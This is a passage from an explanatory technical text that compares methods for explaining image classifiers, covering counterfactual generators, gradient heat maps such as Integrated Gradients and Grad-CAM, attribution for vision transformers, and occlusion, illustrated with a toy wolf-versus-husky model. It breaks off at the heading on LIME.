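4. Increase λ until the classifier's output, which runs from 0 to 1, has fallen by 0.6 or starts to rise again.

The target prediction was 0.6 because crossing the decision boundary at 0.5 did not always change the image visibly. On the flawed smile classifier, Latent Shift visibly changed the eyebrows.

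To measure such effects, Cohen and colleagues run a second classifier on each counterfactual and compute the *relative change*, which is the change in the second classifier's output divided by the change in the first's. A value of 1 means both outputs changed equally, 0 means the second did not change, and a negative value means they changed in opposite directions. In their example, the relative change of the arched-eyebrow output was 0.01 for the original smile classifier and 0.97 for the flawed one.

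### Big noses and pointy noses

In the same paper, Cohen and colleagues examined two face classifiers, one for big noses and one for pointy noses. Three gradient-based heat-map methods highlighted the nose for both, and the classifiers couldn't be told apart from the maps.

When a counterfactual edit lowered the output for "pointy nose", the output for "big nose" usually rose, with an average relative change of −0.86. When the edit targeted "big nose" instead, the average was −0.42. So the two classifiers respond to different properties of the same pixels, largely in opposite directions.

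Counterfactuals also helped distinguish what a classifier relies on from what is only correlated with its output. The labels "male" and "big nose" are strongly correlated in the training data, as are the classifiers' outputs for them, but counterfactuals for "big nose" did not change the "male" output on average. The labels "pointy nose" and "smiling" are only weakly correlated, yet counterfactuals for "pointy nose" changed the "smiling" output by 0.29 on average. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the classifier itself introduced this relationship.

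The second classifier is an imperfect measure, though. Cohen and colleagues imagine a cow classifier and a chicken classifier that both give lower outputs for beaches. A counterfactual that adds a beach would lower both outputs, and anyone using the second to measure how chicken-like the image is would wrongly conclude that it had become less so. Cohen and colleagues' face classifiers also differ only in the last layer, which makes shared flaws more likely.

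### Diffusion models

Recent methods mostly use diffusion models. A program adds enough noise to a photograph to hide its details but not its layout. The diffusion model then removes the noise in steps, and at each step the program shifts the image along the classifier's gradient towards the target class. According to *FiRe* (2026), *DiME* introduced this approach to counterfactuals. *DiME* is slow because the classifier needs a clean image at every step. *FastDiME* estimates the clean image in a single step, but errors in the estimate can make the gradients unstable. *ACE* starts from an adversarial search and passes its gradients through a diffusion model, which filters out much of the noise.

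Even a natural-looking change can be adversarial. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* that a classifier's output also has small irregularities among realistic images, and a search for the smallest change may exploit one of them. Their method, *SCE*, therefore trains a second network to imitate the classifier with smoother gradients, and follows those gradients instead. In one test on synthetic images, removing the smoothing cut the share of successful searches from 100% to 2%. The toy classifier shows why this can happen. Its slope for snow is zero at 0.9, and the average slope is positive only over a range that includes levels below 0.5.

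Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed *CLEAR*, one of the newest methods, to reduce conflict between the classifier and the generator. The generator works on latent codes. At each step it computes a velocity v, the direction in which the code should move to become a natural image. The classifier's gradient gives another direction, u. If u points partly against v, CLEAR splits u into a part parallel to v and a part at right angles to it. It keeps the part at right angles and weakens the parallel part, removing it entirely when the cosine of the angle between u and v is −0.5 or lower.

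CLEAR also confines the edit to a region. It uses *Grad-CAM*, a method that computes a coarse heat map, to find the pixels most relevant to the target class. For smiles, it keeps the top 5%, takes the largest connected patch and adds a small margin. The final image has the original pixels outside this region.

Both steps make the pictures cleaner, but they could also hide a spurious feature. If a classifier relies on a hospital tag, and such tags were rare in the generator's training data, the generator's velocity may oppose drawing the tag, in which case CLEAR will weaken that part of the gradient. And if Grad-CAM highlights the bone instead of the corner with the tag, the tag can't change. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues argue that a crude counterfactual that reveals the right feature is more valuable than a beautiful one that doesn't.

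### Exact edits in an invertible network

An *invertible network* removes the mismatch between classifier and generator, because the same network does both jobs. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, trained one to tell apart two kinds of synthetic animal built from blocks. The network φ turns an image x into a list of features, z = φ(x), and its inverse φ⁻¹ turns the features back into exactly the same image. The logit is a weighted sum of the features,

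f(x) = wᵀz + b,

where wᵀz means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. A positive logit means one animal and a negative logit the other. To make a counterfactual, Sixt and colleagues add α times the weights to the features and invert the network:

x′ = φ⁻¹(z + αw).

When the network processes x′, it recovers exactly the features z + αw, because φ undoes φ⁻¹. The new logit is

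f(x′) = wᵀ(z + αw) + b = f(x) + α·wᵀw.

The logit therefore changes by exactly α·wᵀw, so α can be calculated without a search. Setting α = −f(x)/(wᵀw) puts the image on the boundary. For example, if f(x) = 1.1 and wᵀw = 4, then α is −0.275, and any value slightly below that changes the prediction. This is the smallest change that reaches the boundary, measured by Euclidean distance between feature lists, because the logit changes fastest in the direction of w.

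However, the shortest route between two feature lists may not produce the smallest visible change. Moving along w also changes every feature with a non-zero weight, so if the classifier relies on both the colour and the shape of an animal, both can change in the same image. The derivation also applies only to networks built to be invertible, and few classifiers in use are built that way.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, use similar arithmetic for ordinary classifiers, but change one feature at a time. Their method, *DiDAE*, encodes a photograph with a large pretrained vision model and represents the encoding using a dictionary of directions, each meant to correspond to one recognisable feature. An edit moves the encoding a distance δ along one direction v, and a diffusion model generates the edited image.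 A linear approximation of the classifier, with weights w, predicts that the score will change by δ·wᵀv.

Neither the linear approximation nor the drawing is exact, so DiDAE runs the real classifier on the new image. Bender, Kunz and colleagues count a *verified flip* only if the classifier's answer changes and the new image's encoding shows that the chosen feature moved in the intended direction. These checks don't rule out changes in other features.

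One test used a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. Edits along a dictionary direction labelled "tracks" produced 40 verified flips in the prediction. Comparing the images before and after the edits showed that the label was too broad, because the direction represented a central view down a receding track rather than rails anywhere in the picture.

### Patches from real photographs

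In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) use features from a second photograph, which the classifier already assigns to the target class, instead of a generator. They run both photographs through the network up to its last convolutional layer, which outputs a grid of cells, each with a list of features for one part of the image. Then they replace as few of the first photograph's cells as possible with cells from the second to change the prediction.

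Trying every set of replacements would take too long, so the program makes one replacement at a time. For a grid of 16 by 16 cells, it tests all 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs of cells, keeps the replacement that raises the probability of the target class most, and repeats the search if the prediction hasn't changed. In a test on bird photographs, a faster version based on gradients found the same solution about 80% of the time.

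The method highlights one region in each of two real photographs. For a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant, both seabirds, it highlighted the beaks. The viewer learns that replacing the auklet's beak with the cormorant's would push the classifier's prediction towards "cormorant".

The program swaps features inside the network, so the whole classifier never processes a photograph of an auklet with a cormorant's beak. A cell near the beak may also contain information about the surroundings, because earlier layers combine neighbouring parts of the image. The viewer still has to work out whether the beak's colour, length or shape mattered. A different cormorant photograph might also have led to a different region. Swapping a few cells is also a poor way to show that a classifier relies on the overall brightness of a scan.

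### Changes that come from the generator

When an autoencoder or a diffusion model makes the counterfactual, some of the difference from the photograph may have nothing to do with the classifier, because encoding and decoding a photograph changes it slightly even without an edit. Cohen and colleagues allow for this by comparing the counterfactual with the decoded, unedited photograph instead of the original. CLEAR solves the same problem outside the edited region by restoring the original pixels there.

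Correlated features are harder to separate. Bender, Kunz and colleagues describe a classifier for blond hair, trained on faces where blond hair is correlated with being female and wearing heavy makeup. Methods that make one edit per classifier tend to change hair, makeup and gender together. The classifier may rely on all three, or the generator may have changed makeup and gender because they accompany blond hair in its own training data. To find out, an auditor would have to restore the features one by one and rerun the classifier.

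The generator can also fail to change features that the classifier relies on. Cohen and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained on a broad collection of photographs had difficulty altering the features of birds, and they warn that such limits can prevent users from detecting spurious features. If a hospital tag never appears among the changes in a set of counterfactuals, that is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores it.

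### True and false counterfactuals

Delzer and Bender call a counterfactual *true* if it changes the feature that defines the class and *false* if it changes only a spurious one. Their example is a smile classifier trained on faces with a watermark, which was bolder on most of the smiling faces. One counterfactual changed the prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" by adding a smile, and another did so by making the watermark bolder without changing the mouth.

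The second image is false only because the person still isn't smiling. It is a correct explanation, and it is more useful for an audit than the first because it shows that the classifier relies on the watermark. The share of true counterfactuals, which Delzer and Bender call *feedback accuracy*, can therefore serve as a rough measure of how far a classifier relies on the right features.

A person who knows the task, or a classifier known to be free of the bias, has to judge whether each changed image still belongs to its original class. A face covered in adversarial noise still belongs to "not smiling", so judging by class alone would count it as false even though it reveals no spurious feature. The judge therefore also needs to check what changed.

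### Several counterfactuals for one photograph

A photograph can have more than one valid counterfactual. In the toy model, an image with a = 0.9 and s = 0.3 has a logit of 0.6. Halving the snow to 0.15 changes the prediction to "husky", and so does lowering the animal evidence to 0.3. A method that returns only the smallest change would return the change to the snow and omit the change to the animal.

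SCE looks for alternative counterfactuals by blocking changes it has already made. If the first counterfactual removes a bow tie, the next has to keep it and change something else. For one smiling face, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues obtained one counterfactual with heavy makeup over the smile and another with a black outline around the face and the smile untouched. For blond hair, one counterfactual darkened the hair, while another changed male and female facial features, which exposed a probable spurious feature. Bender, Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that blocking works less well for features that overlap, which is one reason they built DiDAE around directions instead of regions.

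### How researchers score counterfactuals

The simplest score is the *flip rate*, the share of attempts that change the classifier's prediction. Adversarial noise would score very well on this measure, so researchers also use the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses a separate network to compare the features of the counterfactuals with those of real photographs. A lower FID is better. Improving one score can worsen the other. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that an existing method's image quality dropped sharply when it had to flip every image, and that it produced smiles with glowing teeth.

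CLEAR is among the strongest methods on these scores. In a test on smiles, Zeng and colleagues report an FID of 2.18 and a flip rate of 99.6%. The next best method by FID, MaskDiME, scored 2.51 and 99.4% and took 2.5 times as long. DiME had an FID of 18.1. But Boreiko and colleagues warn that a method can get an excellent FID by hardly changing the photographs. CLEAR restores most of the original pixels, which partly explains its low FID.

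Numbers from different papers are also hard to compare. Zeng and colleagues list a flip rate of 95% for ACE when it changes the apparent age of faces, while *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) lists 63.45%. *CounterFlow* (2026) relies on its FID scores only to compare methods under the same protocol.

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues added two scores that come closer than flip rate or FID to measuring whether a counterfactual reveals what the classifier relies on. The first is the share of successful counterfactuals that also change the answer of a second network, trained to imitate the classifier from different starting weights. Adversarial noise often fails to change the second network's answer. The second score, *gain*, measures how much the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. An unbiased model picks out the false counterfactuals,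 and the researchers add them to the training data with their original labels and train the classifier further. If accuracy on unbiased data rises from 80% to 90%, half of the errors have gone, so the gain is 50%.

The table shows the results for a smile classifier with a planted copyright tag.

| Method | Flip rate (%) | Flips that transfer (%) | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 37.8 |
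| DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 8.25 |
| SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 69.6 |

DiME changed the classifier's prediction in nearly nine attempts out of ten, but its edits rarely affected the imitation and hardly helped to repair the classifier. SCE did best on all three scores, though its own search also uses an imitation of the classifier, which may give it an advantage on transfer. Bender, Kunz and colleagues concede that meaningless edits can score well on such measures if the edits transfer between the networks involved, and they give more weight to gain.

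Gain also depends on the set-up. Both Bender papers use a synthetic dataset called Square, in which the brightness of a square defines the class and the brightness of the background is spurious. DiME's gain on it was 9.3% in the 2025 paper and 69.1% in the 2026 paper, which used a differently trained classifier. In the 2026 comparison, SCE had the highest gain, 90.6%, but took about 50 seconds per counterfactual. DiDAE reached 77.0% and made about 48 counterfactuals per second. CLEAR was not in this comparison, and none of Zeng and colleagues' tasks has a planted feature, so CLEAR's excellent image scores do not show how well it would expose such a feature.

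## Heat maps computed from gradients

To make a gradient-based heat map, a program runs the photograph through the classifier, works backwards from the logit to score how the logit depends on each part of the photograph, and draws the scores over the picture. This doesn't require an image generator or a search for a better image. The program does need access to the inside of the network, because a service that returns only the classifier's answers doesn't provide gradients.

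### The plain gradient and saturation

The saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues takes a single backward pass. The score of the pixel in row i and column j is

M_ij = max_c |∂S/∂x_ijc|,

where S is the logit and c runs over the pixel's three colour values. A high score means that a tiny change to at least one of these values would move the logit a lot. The map has one score per pixel, so it no longer shows which colour mattered.

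Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around objects in an ImageNet competition. With five guesses per image, their method failed on 46.4% of the test images, while the winning entry, which had trained on object locations, failed on 29.9%. The maps therefore contain information about where objects are, even though the network was trained only on class labels. But the evidence a classifier uses may not be on the object, as when it relies on a hospital tag.

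The toy classifier's "wolf" logit is f = a + 4·min(s, 0.5) − 1.5, and the photograph has animal evidence a = 0.6 and snow s = 0.9. The gradient with respect to (a, s) is (1, 0), so the snow gets a score of zero, even though removing it would lower the logit by 2.0 and change the answer. The effect of snow has *saturated*, meaning that small changes in s no longer affect the logit. With less snow (s = 0.1), the gradient is (1, 4).

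*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an even smaller example. Most image classifiers contain ReLU units, which output positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 its gradient is zero, although only x could have raised the output.

### Gradient times input

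The plain gradient also measures sensitivity rather than contribution. In a linear model, the contribution of input i is its weight times its value, w_i·x_i, and these products add up to the output apart from a constant. *Gradient times input* applies the same idea to a deep network and scores each pixel value as

x_i · ∂S/∂x_i.

For the toy photograph, this gives (0.6, 0). The animal's score now equals its contribution, but multiplying the snow's zero gradient by 0.9 still gives zero.

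The multiplication also introduces a fault, because a pixel with a value of 0 can never get a score. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that if the software encodes black as 0, the map for a black ball on a white background will leave the ball blank. Black lettering on a hospital tag would vanish in the same way. If the software centres pixel values so that 0 means mid-grey, grey pixels vanish instead. Smilkov and colleagues add that the maps look sharper partly because the photograph's own edges show through.

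### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps are speckled, with bright pixels scattered over areas where a person sees nothing of interest. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient fluctuates over very short distances. They followed one pixel's gradient while changing a photograph so slightly that a person could not see the difference, and it swung widely. SmoothGrad therefore averages the maps of many noisy copies:

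M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise).

Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 noisy copies. Each score is then the average sensitivity across images close to the photograph.

Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye, on 200 images, and found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than the plain gradient's. But a more coherent map is not necessarily more accurate. They acknowledge that the scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision, in which case averaging would hide a real property of the network.

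Averaging helps with saturation only if the noise moves some copies out of the flat region. With 20% noise, about 2.3% of the toy photograph's noisy copies have s below 0.5, where the slope is 4, so the average slope for snow is about 0.09. For a photograph with s = 0.6, about 31% of the copies fall below 0.5 and the average slope is 1.2, even though removing the snow lowers the logit by 2.0 in both photographs.

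### Guided backpropagation

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced *guided backpropagation*, which changes the backward pass. An ordinary gradient calculation blocks the signal at every ReLU whose input was negative when the network processed the photograph. An earlier method, the deconvolutional network, instead blocks negative signals during the backward pass. Guided backpropagation applies both rules, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains. The table shows the effect of each rule on four ReLU units.

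| Input to the unit | Signal coming back | Plain gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| −4 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation is meant to keep only what pushes the logit up. Smilkov and colleagues found that it gave the sharpest maps of the methods they compared, but that it often failed on uniform backgrounds and was the worst at separating two objects of different classes in one image.

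Its scores also have no clear meaning, because after the extra blocking they are no longer the gradient of the logit. Two ways of building the toy classifier from ReLU units show the consequence:

- Network A: f = a − 4·ReLU(0.5 − s) + 0.5
- Network B: f = a + 4·ReLU(s) − 4·ReLU(s − 0.5) − 1.5

Networks A and B give the same logit for every image. On the photograph with s = 0.9, the only ReLU in network A is off, so guided backpropagation scores the snow 0. In network B both units are on, and the signals coming back to them are 4 and −4. The plain gradient adds these to get 0, but guided backpropagation discards the −4 and scores the snow 4. An auditor using guided backpropagation would draw opposite conclusions about two classifiers that behave identically. Randomisation tests have since also raised doubt about whether these crisp maps depend at all on what the network has learned.

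### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues started from two requirements. *Sensitivity* means that if the input differs from a reference in one feature and the output differs too, that feature must get a non-zero score. *Implementation invariance* means that networks with identical outputs must get identical scores. The plain gradient fails sensitivity because of saturation, and guided backpropagation fails both requirements.

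*Integrated Gradients* meets both requirements by adding up gradients along a path. The path begins at a *baseline input* x′, often a black image, which stands for the absence of the features, and runs in a straight line to the photograph x. The score of input i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

With a black baseline, the path is a series of copies of the photograph that brighten from black to normal. A program averages the gradient over these copies and multiplies the result by the difference between the photograph and the baseline. The resulting scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property known as *completeness*.

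For the toy photograph and a baseline of (0, 0), the path runs through the points (0.6α, 0.9α). The slope for the animal is always 1, so its score is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The slope for snow is 4 until 0.9α reaches 0.5, at α = 0.556, and zero after that. It averages 2.22, so the score for snow is 0.9 × 2.22 = 2.0. The two scores add up to 2.6, which equals f(x) − f(0) = 1.1 − (−1.5). Each score also matches the drop in the logit when a tester removes that feature.

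The program approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps sufficient. Completeness can be used to check whether there are enough steps. With 5 steps, the snow scores 1.44 and the total is 2.04, short of the 2.6 that completeness requires. With 20 steps, the snow scores 1.98.

When features interact, the scores may not match the effect of removing each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight path, x₁ is always the smaller, so it gets the whole score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. But setting either input to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0, so the function relies on both. Shapley values, which average over the orders in which features can appear, give each input one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

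They also claimed that Integrated Gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. Other researchers found counterexamples, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) proved uniqueness from different sets of assumptions. These proofs make the formula less arbitrary, but the user still has to choose the baseline.

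### The choice of baseline

An Integrated Gradients score measures a difference from a baseline, so the same photograph can have many correct explanations, depending on the baseline chosen. The table gives the toy results for four baselines.

| Baseline (a, s) | Logit of baseline | Score for animal | Score for snow | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (0, 0) | −1.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Some snow (0, 0.3) | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
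| More snow (0, 0.6) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Clear wolf on grass (0.8, 0) | −0.7 | −0.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

If the baseline already contains enough snow to saturate the logit, the snow's score again falls to zero. With a clear wolf as the baseline, the animal in the photograph gets a negative score for "wolf".

For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that the network scores near zero and that carries no signal of its own, such as a black image. But objects can be black too. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates each pixel's score into two factors, the pixel's distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradient. A black pixel is at zero distance from a black baseline, so its score is zero however strongly the network responds to it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that much of the path from a black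 image consists of inputs unlike anything in the training data, so training did not constrain the gradients there.

Other common baselines are a white image, random noise, the average colour of the dataset and a blurred copy of the photograph. According to *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025), such baselines often give inconsistent explanations, and no image is neutral for every purpose. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared baselines on 500 ImageNet images using DiffID, where higher scores are better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy.

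One remedy is to average over many baselines. *Expected Gradients* draws them from the dataset, which makes the scores more stable, as *FRInGe* (2026) notes. However, if half the radiographs in the dataset carry a hospital tag, half the baselines will carry it too, though they are supposed to represent its absence. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) instead chooses baselines to fit the question. To explain why a classifier found a tumour in a tissue slide, it uses patches from slides without tumours as baselines.

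An auditor who suspects that the classifier relies on a hospital tag could use the same radiograph with the tag painted out as the baseline. Every other pixel then has a score of zero, and by completeness the scores of the tag's pixels add up to the change in the logit caused by adding the tag. But the auditor can get the same total without gradients by running the classifier on both images and subtracting the logits. Integrated Gradients is more useful when the auditor doesn't yet know which feature to remove.

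### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) also divides up the output, but does so one layer at a time. It starts with the logit as the "relevance" of the output unit, and each unit passes its relevance back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. In the simplest version,

R_i = Σ_j [x_i·w_ij / Σ_k x_k·w_kj] · R_j,

where x_i is the output of unit i and w_ij is the weight of its connection to unit j. If a unit with relevance 2 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, it passes back 1.5 and 0.5. Practical versions add a small number to the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero, and often use different rules for different layers.

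LRP needs a suitable rule for every kind of layer, and its scores can differ between networks that compute the same function in different ways. For the toy photograph, the snow unit in network A outputs 0, so the animal receives all of the relevance, 1.1. In the equivalent network B, the animal contributes 0.6 and the two snow units contribute 3.6 and −1.6. Dividing the 1.1 in proportion to these contributions gives the animal 0.25 and the snow 0.85. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrated this failure of implementation invariance with another pair of equivalent networks.

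That is a serious drawback for someone who wants to know how the classifier would respond to an edit. It matters less to a researcher who wants to trace the calculation inside one network, since networks A and B do calculate differently.

### Grad-CAM

*Grad-CAM* avoids pixel-level noise by stopping the backward pass early. The last convolutional layer of a network outputs a set of *feature maps*, each a coarse grid showing how strongly one learned feature is present in each part of the image. Grad-CAM gives feature map A^k a weight α_k, which is the gradient of the logit with respect to the map's cells, averaged over all the cells. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

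L = ReLU(Σ_k α_k·A^k).

A high score means that features which raise the logit are strongly present in that part of the image. Bau (2024) points out in *Salience Maps* that the averaging step has no simple theoretical justification and is supported mainly by its good results in practice.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) reports that the grid usually has only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. In a 7 by 7 grid, each cell covers 1,024 pixels, so software has to enlarge the map, and a small tag becomes a blob. Earlier layers have grids of up to 56 by 56 cells, but their maps are noisier. The paper's method, RefineCAM, multiplies maps from early and late layers to combine the detail of the early maps with the class information of the late ones.

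Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, so a collar that lowers the "wolf" logit looks the same as an irrelevant patch of sky. Saturation in the steps after the chosen layer can also affect Grad-CAM. Suppose the toy classifier has one 7 by 7 feature map for the animal and another for snow, with averages a and s. The animal's map gets a weight of 1/49 and the snow's map gets 0, so Grad-CAM highlights only the animal.

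The table compares the seven methods on the photograph with a = 0.6 and s = 0.9.

| Method | What it needs | What a score means | Resolution | Animal, snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | One gradient | Effect of a tiny change | Pixel | 1, 0 |
| Gradient times input | One gradient | Contribution, if the network were linear | Pixel | 0.6, 0 |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients for about 50 noisy copies | Average effect of a tiny change nearby | Pixel | 1, 0.09 |
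| Guided backpropagation | ReLU units and an altered backward pass | No exact meaning | Pixel | 1, 0 or 1, 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | A baseline and 20 to 300 gradients | Share of the difference from the baseline | Pixel | 0.6, 2.0 |
| LRP | A rule for each kind of layer | Share of the logit | Pixel | 1.1, 0 or 0.25, 0.85 |
| Grad-CAM | A layer with a spatial grid | Presence of features that raise the logit | Grid cell | Animal only |

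### What a heat map leaves out

As with the two nose classifiers, a heat map can mark the right place without showing which property of it matters. In *NObSP*, Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026) also criticise Grad-CAM and similar methods for not showing how the prediction depends on the pixel values in a region. If a map marks a whole yellow school bus, a tester can separate the effects of colour and shape only by changing one and keeping the other, for instance by turning the bus grey.

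A fine-grained map can at least suggest a property that the network relies on. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of the lesions got positive scores and the interiors got negative ones, so they concluded that the network focuses on the lesion's boundary. This is plausible, and one could test it by blurring the boundary. But Bau warns against taking crisp detail too literally, because the dark pixels between bright ones probably belong to the same shape the network detected.

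Heat maps also represent absent features poorly. The classifier labels a toy photograph with a = 0.6 and no snow as "husky". Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives the snow a score of 0, although adding snow would change the label. With a snowy baseline of (0, 0.9), the score is −2.0, but the map displays that score on whatever occupies the ground, such as grass, so a viewer could easily conclude that the classifier recognises grass. Similarly, heat maps of radiographs without a hospital tag can't show that the classifier relies on tags.

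Drawing the map removes more information. Many programs take absolute values and scale each map to run from 0 to 1, so a feature that moves the logit by 0.1 can look as bright as one that moves it by 10. Smilkov and colleagues also cap the highest 1% of scores, because otherwise a few extreme pixels can leave the rest of the map almost black.

### Vision transformers

Most of these methods date from when image classifiers were convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead represents each patch of the image as a list of numbers called a *token*. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, divided into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 196 tokens. Many models add a *class token* and compute their classification from it. In each block of the network, an *attention* step updates every token with a weighted average of information from the others.

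The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients need only the gradient at the pixels, so they run on a transformer unchanged. Grad-CAM needs feature maps, which a transformer does not have. The usual adaptation discards the class token, arranges the 196 patch tokens in a 14 by 14 grid and treats each position in the tokens' lists of numbers as a feature map.

This leaves open where in the network to take the tokens. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) list six possible places within a single block and warn that the choice changes the mathematical meaning of the map. They examined 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a related method to vision transformers, and found that most did not fully explain how they had done it. Tokens from late blocks are also a poor guide to location, because repeated attention has mixed information from the whole image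 into each of them.

The choice of where to take the tokens can determine whether the method produces a map at all. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) takes them from a normalisation step after the last block. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, could not do this for ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, so they took the tokens at the start of the last block instead. ViT-B/16 classifies from the class token alone, so after the last block the patch tokens have no further effect on the logit and their gradient is zero.

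Two other methods use attention directly. *Attention rollout* multiplies the attention weights of successive blocks to estimate how much each patch has fed into the class token. Each step is

R_L = ½(A_L + I)·R_(L−1),

where A_L holds the attention weights of block L and the identity matrix I stands for the connection that carries each token forward unchanged. No logit appears in this formula, so the map for "wolf" is identical to the map for "husky". *AttnLRP* extends LRP with rules for attention. It divides relevance equally between the attention weights and the information they combine, and uses a linear approximation to pass relevance back through the softmax that produced the weights. The published rules cover standard attention, but not the variants in many newer vision transformers.

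Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 attribution methods on the convolutional network ResNet-50 and seven transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They recorded how often the highest-scoring pixel lay inside a box around the object, and what share of the total score lay on the object itself. The table shows some of the results.

| Network | Grad-CAM: peak in box (%) | Grad-CAM: score on object (%) | Plain gradient: score on object (%) |
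|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98 | 58 | 44 |
| ViT-B/16 | 93 | 56 | 30 |
| Swin-B | 100 | 51 | 29 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 55 | 27 | 38 |
| Random map | 61 | 18 | 18 |

A perfect result on the box test is weaker evidence than it seems, since a random point falls in the box 61% of the time and Grad-CAM placed only about half of its score on the object in Swin-B. In EfficientViT-B2, Grad-CAM's peak hit the box less often than a random point would. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the network's simplified form of attention, which spreads information evenly over the grid. SmoothGrad's peak hit the box 92% of the time on the same network, which suggests that the problem is with Grad-CAM rather than that the network ignores objects.

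The methods' rankings on the eight networks had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A method's success on ResNet-50 is therefore a weak reason to trust it on a transformer. The tests also give higher scores to maps that mark the object, so if a classifier relied on a watermark, a map that correctly marked the watermark would score lower.

### Image-text models

Some models that process images and text together contain *cross-attention*, in which each word token collects information from the image patches. The attention weights include one number for each pair of word and patch. To explain how the model uses the word "snow", a program can combine that word's weights with the gradient of the model's output and arrange the results in the image's patch grid.

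Wall and colleagues consider these weights the clearest source for a map of the image. The block's later outputs belong to the words and no longer have positions in the image, so a grid of them would have no spatial meaning. Anyone making a map also needs to specify which score it explains, because the gradient of a caption's match with the image can give a different map from the gradient of one output word.

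Models such as CLIP encode the image and the text separately and compare the results, so they have no cross-attention between the two. For these models, the similarity between image and text replaces the logit, and the program computes the gradient of that similarity through the image encoder. The map then depends on the wording as well as the photograph, so "a wolf" and "a wolf in the snow" may produce different maps for the same picture.

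## LIME and other methods that hide parts of the image

Another way to score the parts of a photograph is to hide them and record how the classifier's output changes. This requires only the classifier's scores, not its gradients, but it takes hundreds or thousands of runs per photograph. The user must also choose what replaces the hidden parts.

### Occlusion

The simplest of these methods is *occlusion*. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The score for each position is the drop in output when the square covers it. They wanted to know whether the network was locating the object or just using its surroundings. Bau describes one of their examples, in which the output for "Pomeranian" depended very strongly on the dog's face.

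The user has to choose the size of the square. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and considered 35 a good compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one (*Grad-CAM*, 2016). Moving the square in small steps makes the method slow. Agarwal and Nguyen moved a 29-pixel square in steps of 3 pixels, which takes 66 × 66 = 4,356 runs of the classifier for one photograph (*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, 2019).

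Occlusion works well for compact features, such as a hospital tag or a planted trigger, which one square can cover, but it can miss a feature spread over the image. The toy classifier's "wolf" logit is f = a + 4·min(s, 0.5) − 1.5, and the photograph has animal evidence a = 0.6 and snow s = 0.9. Suppose the snow lies in three separate patches that each contribute 0.3 to s. Covering any one of them reduces s to 0.6, which leaves the logit at 1.1, so all three patches get a score of 0. Covering all three would lower the logit by 2.0.

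### LIME step by step

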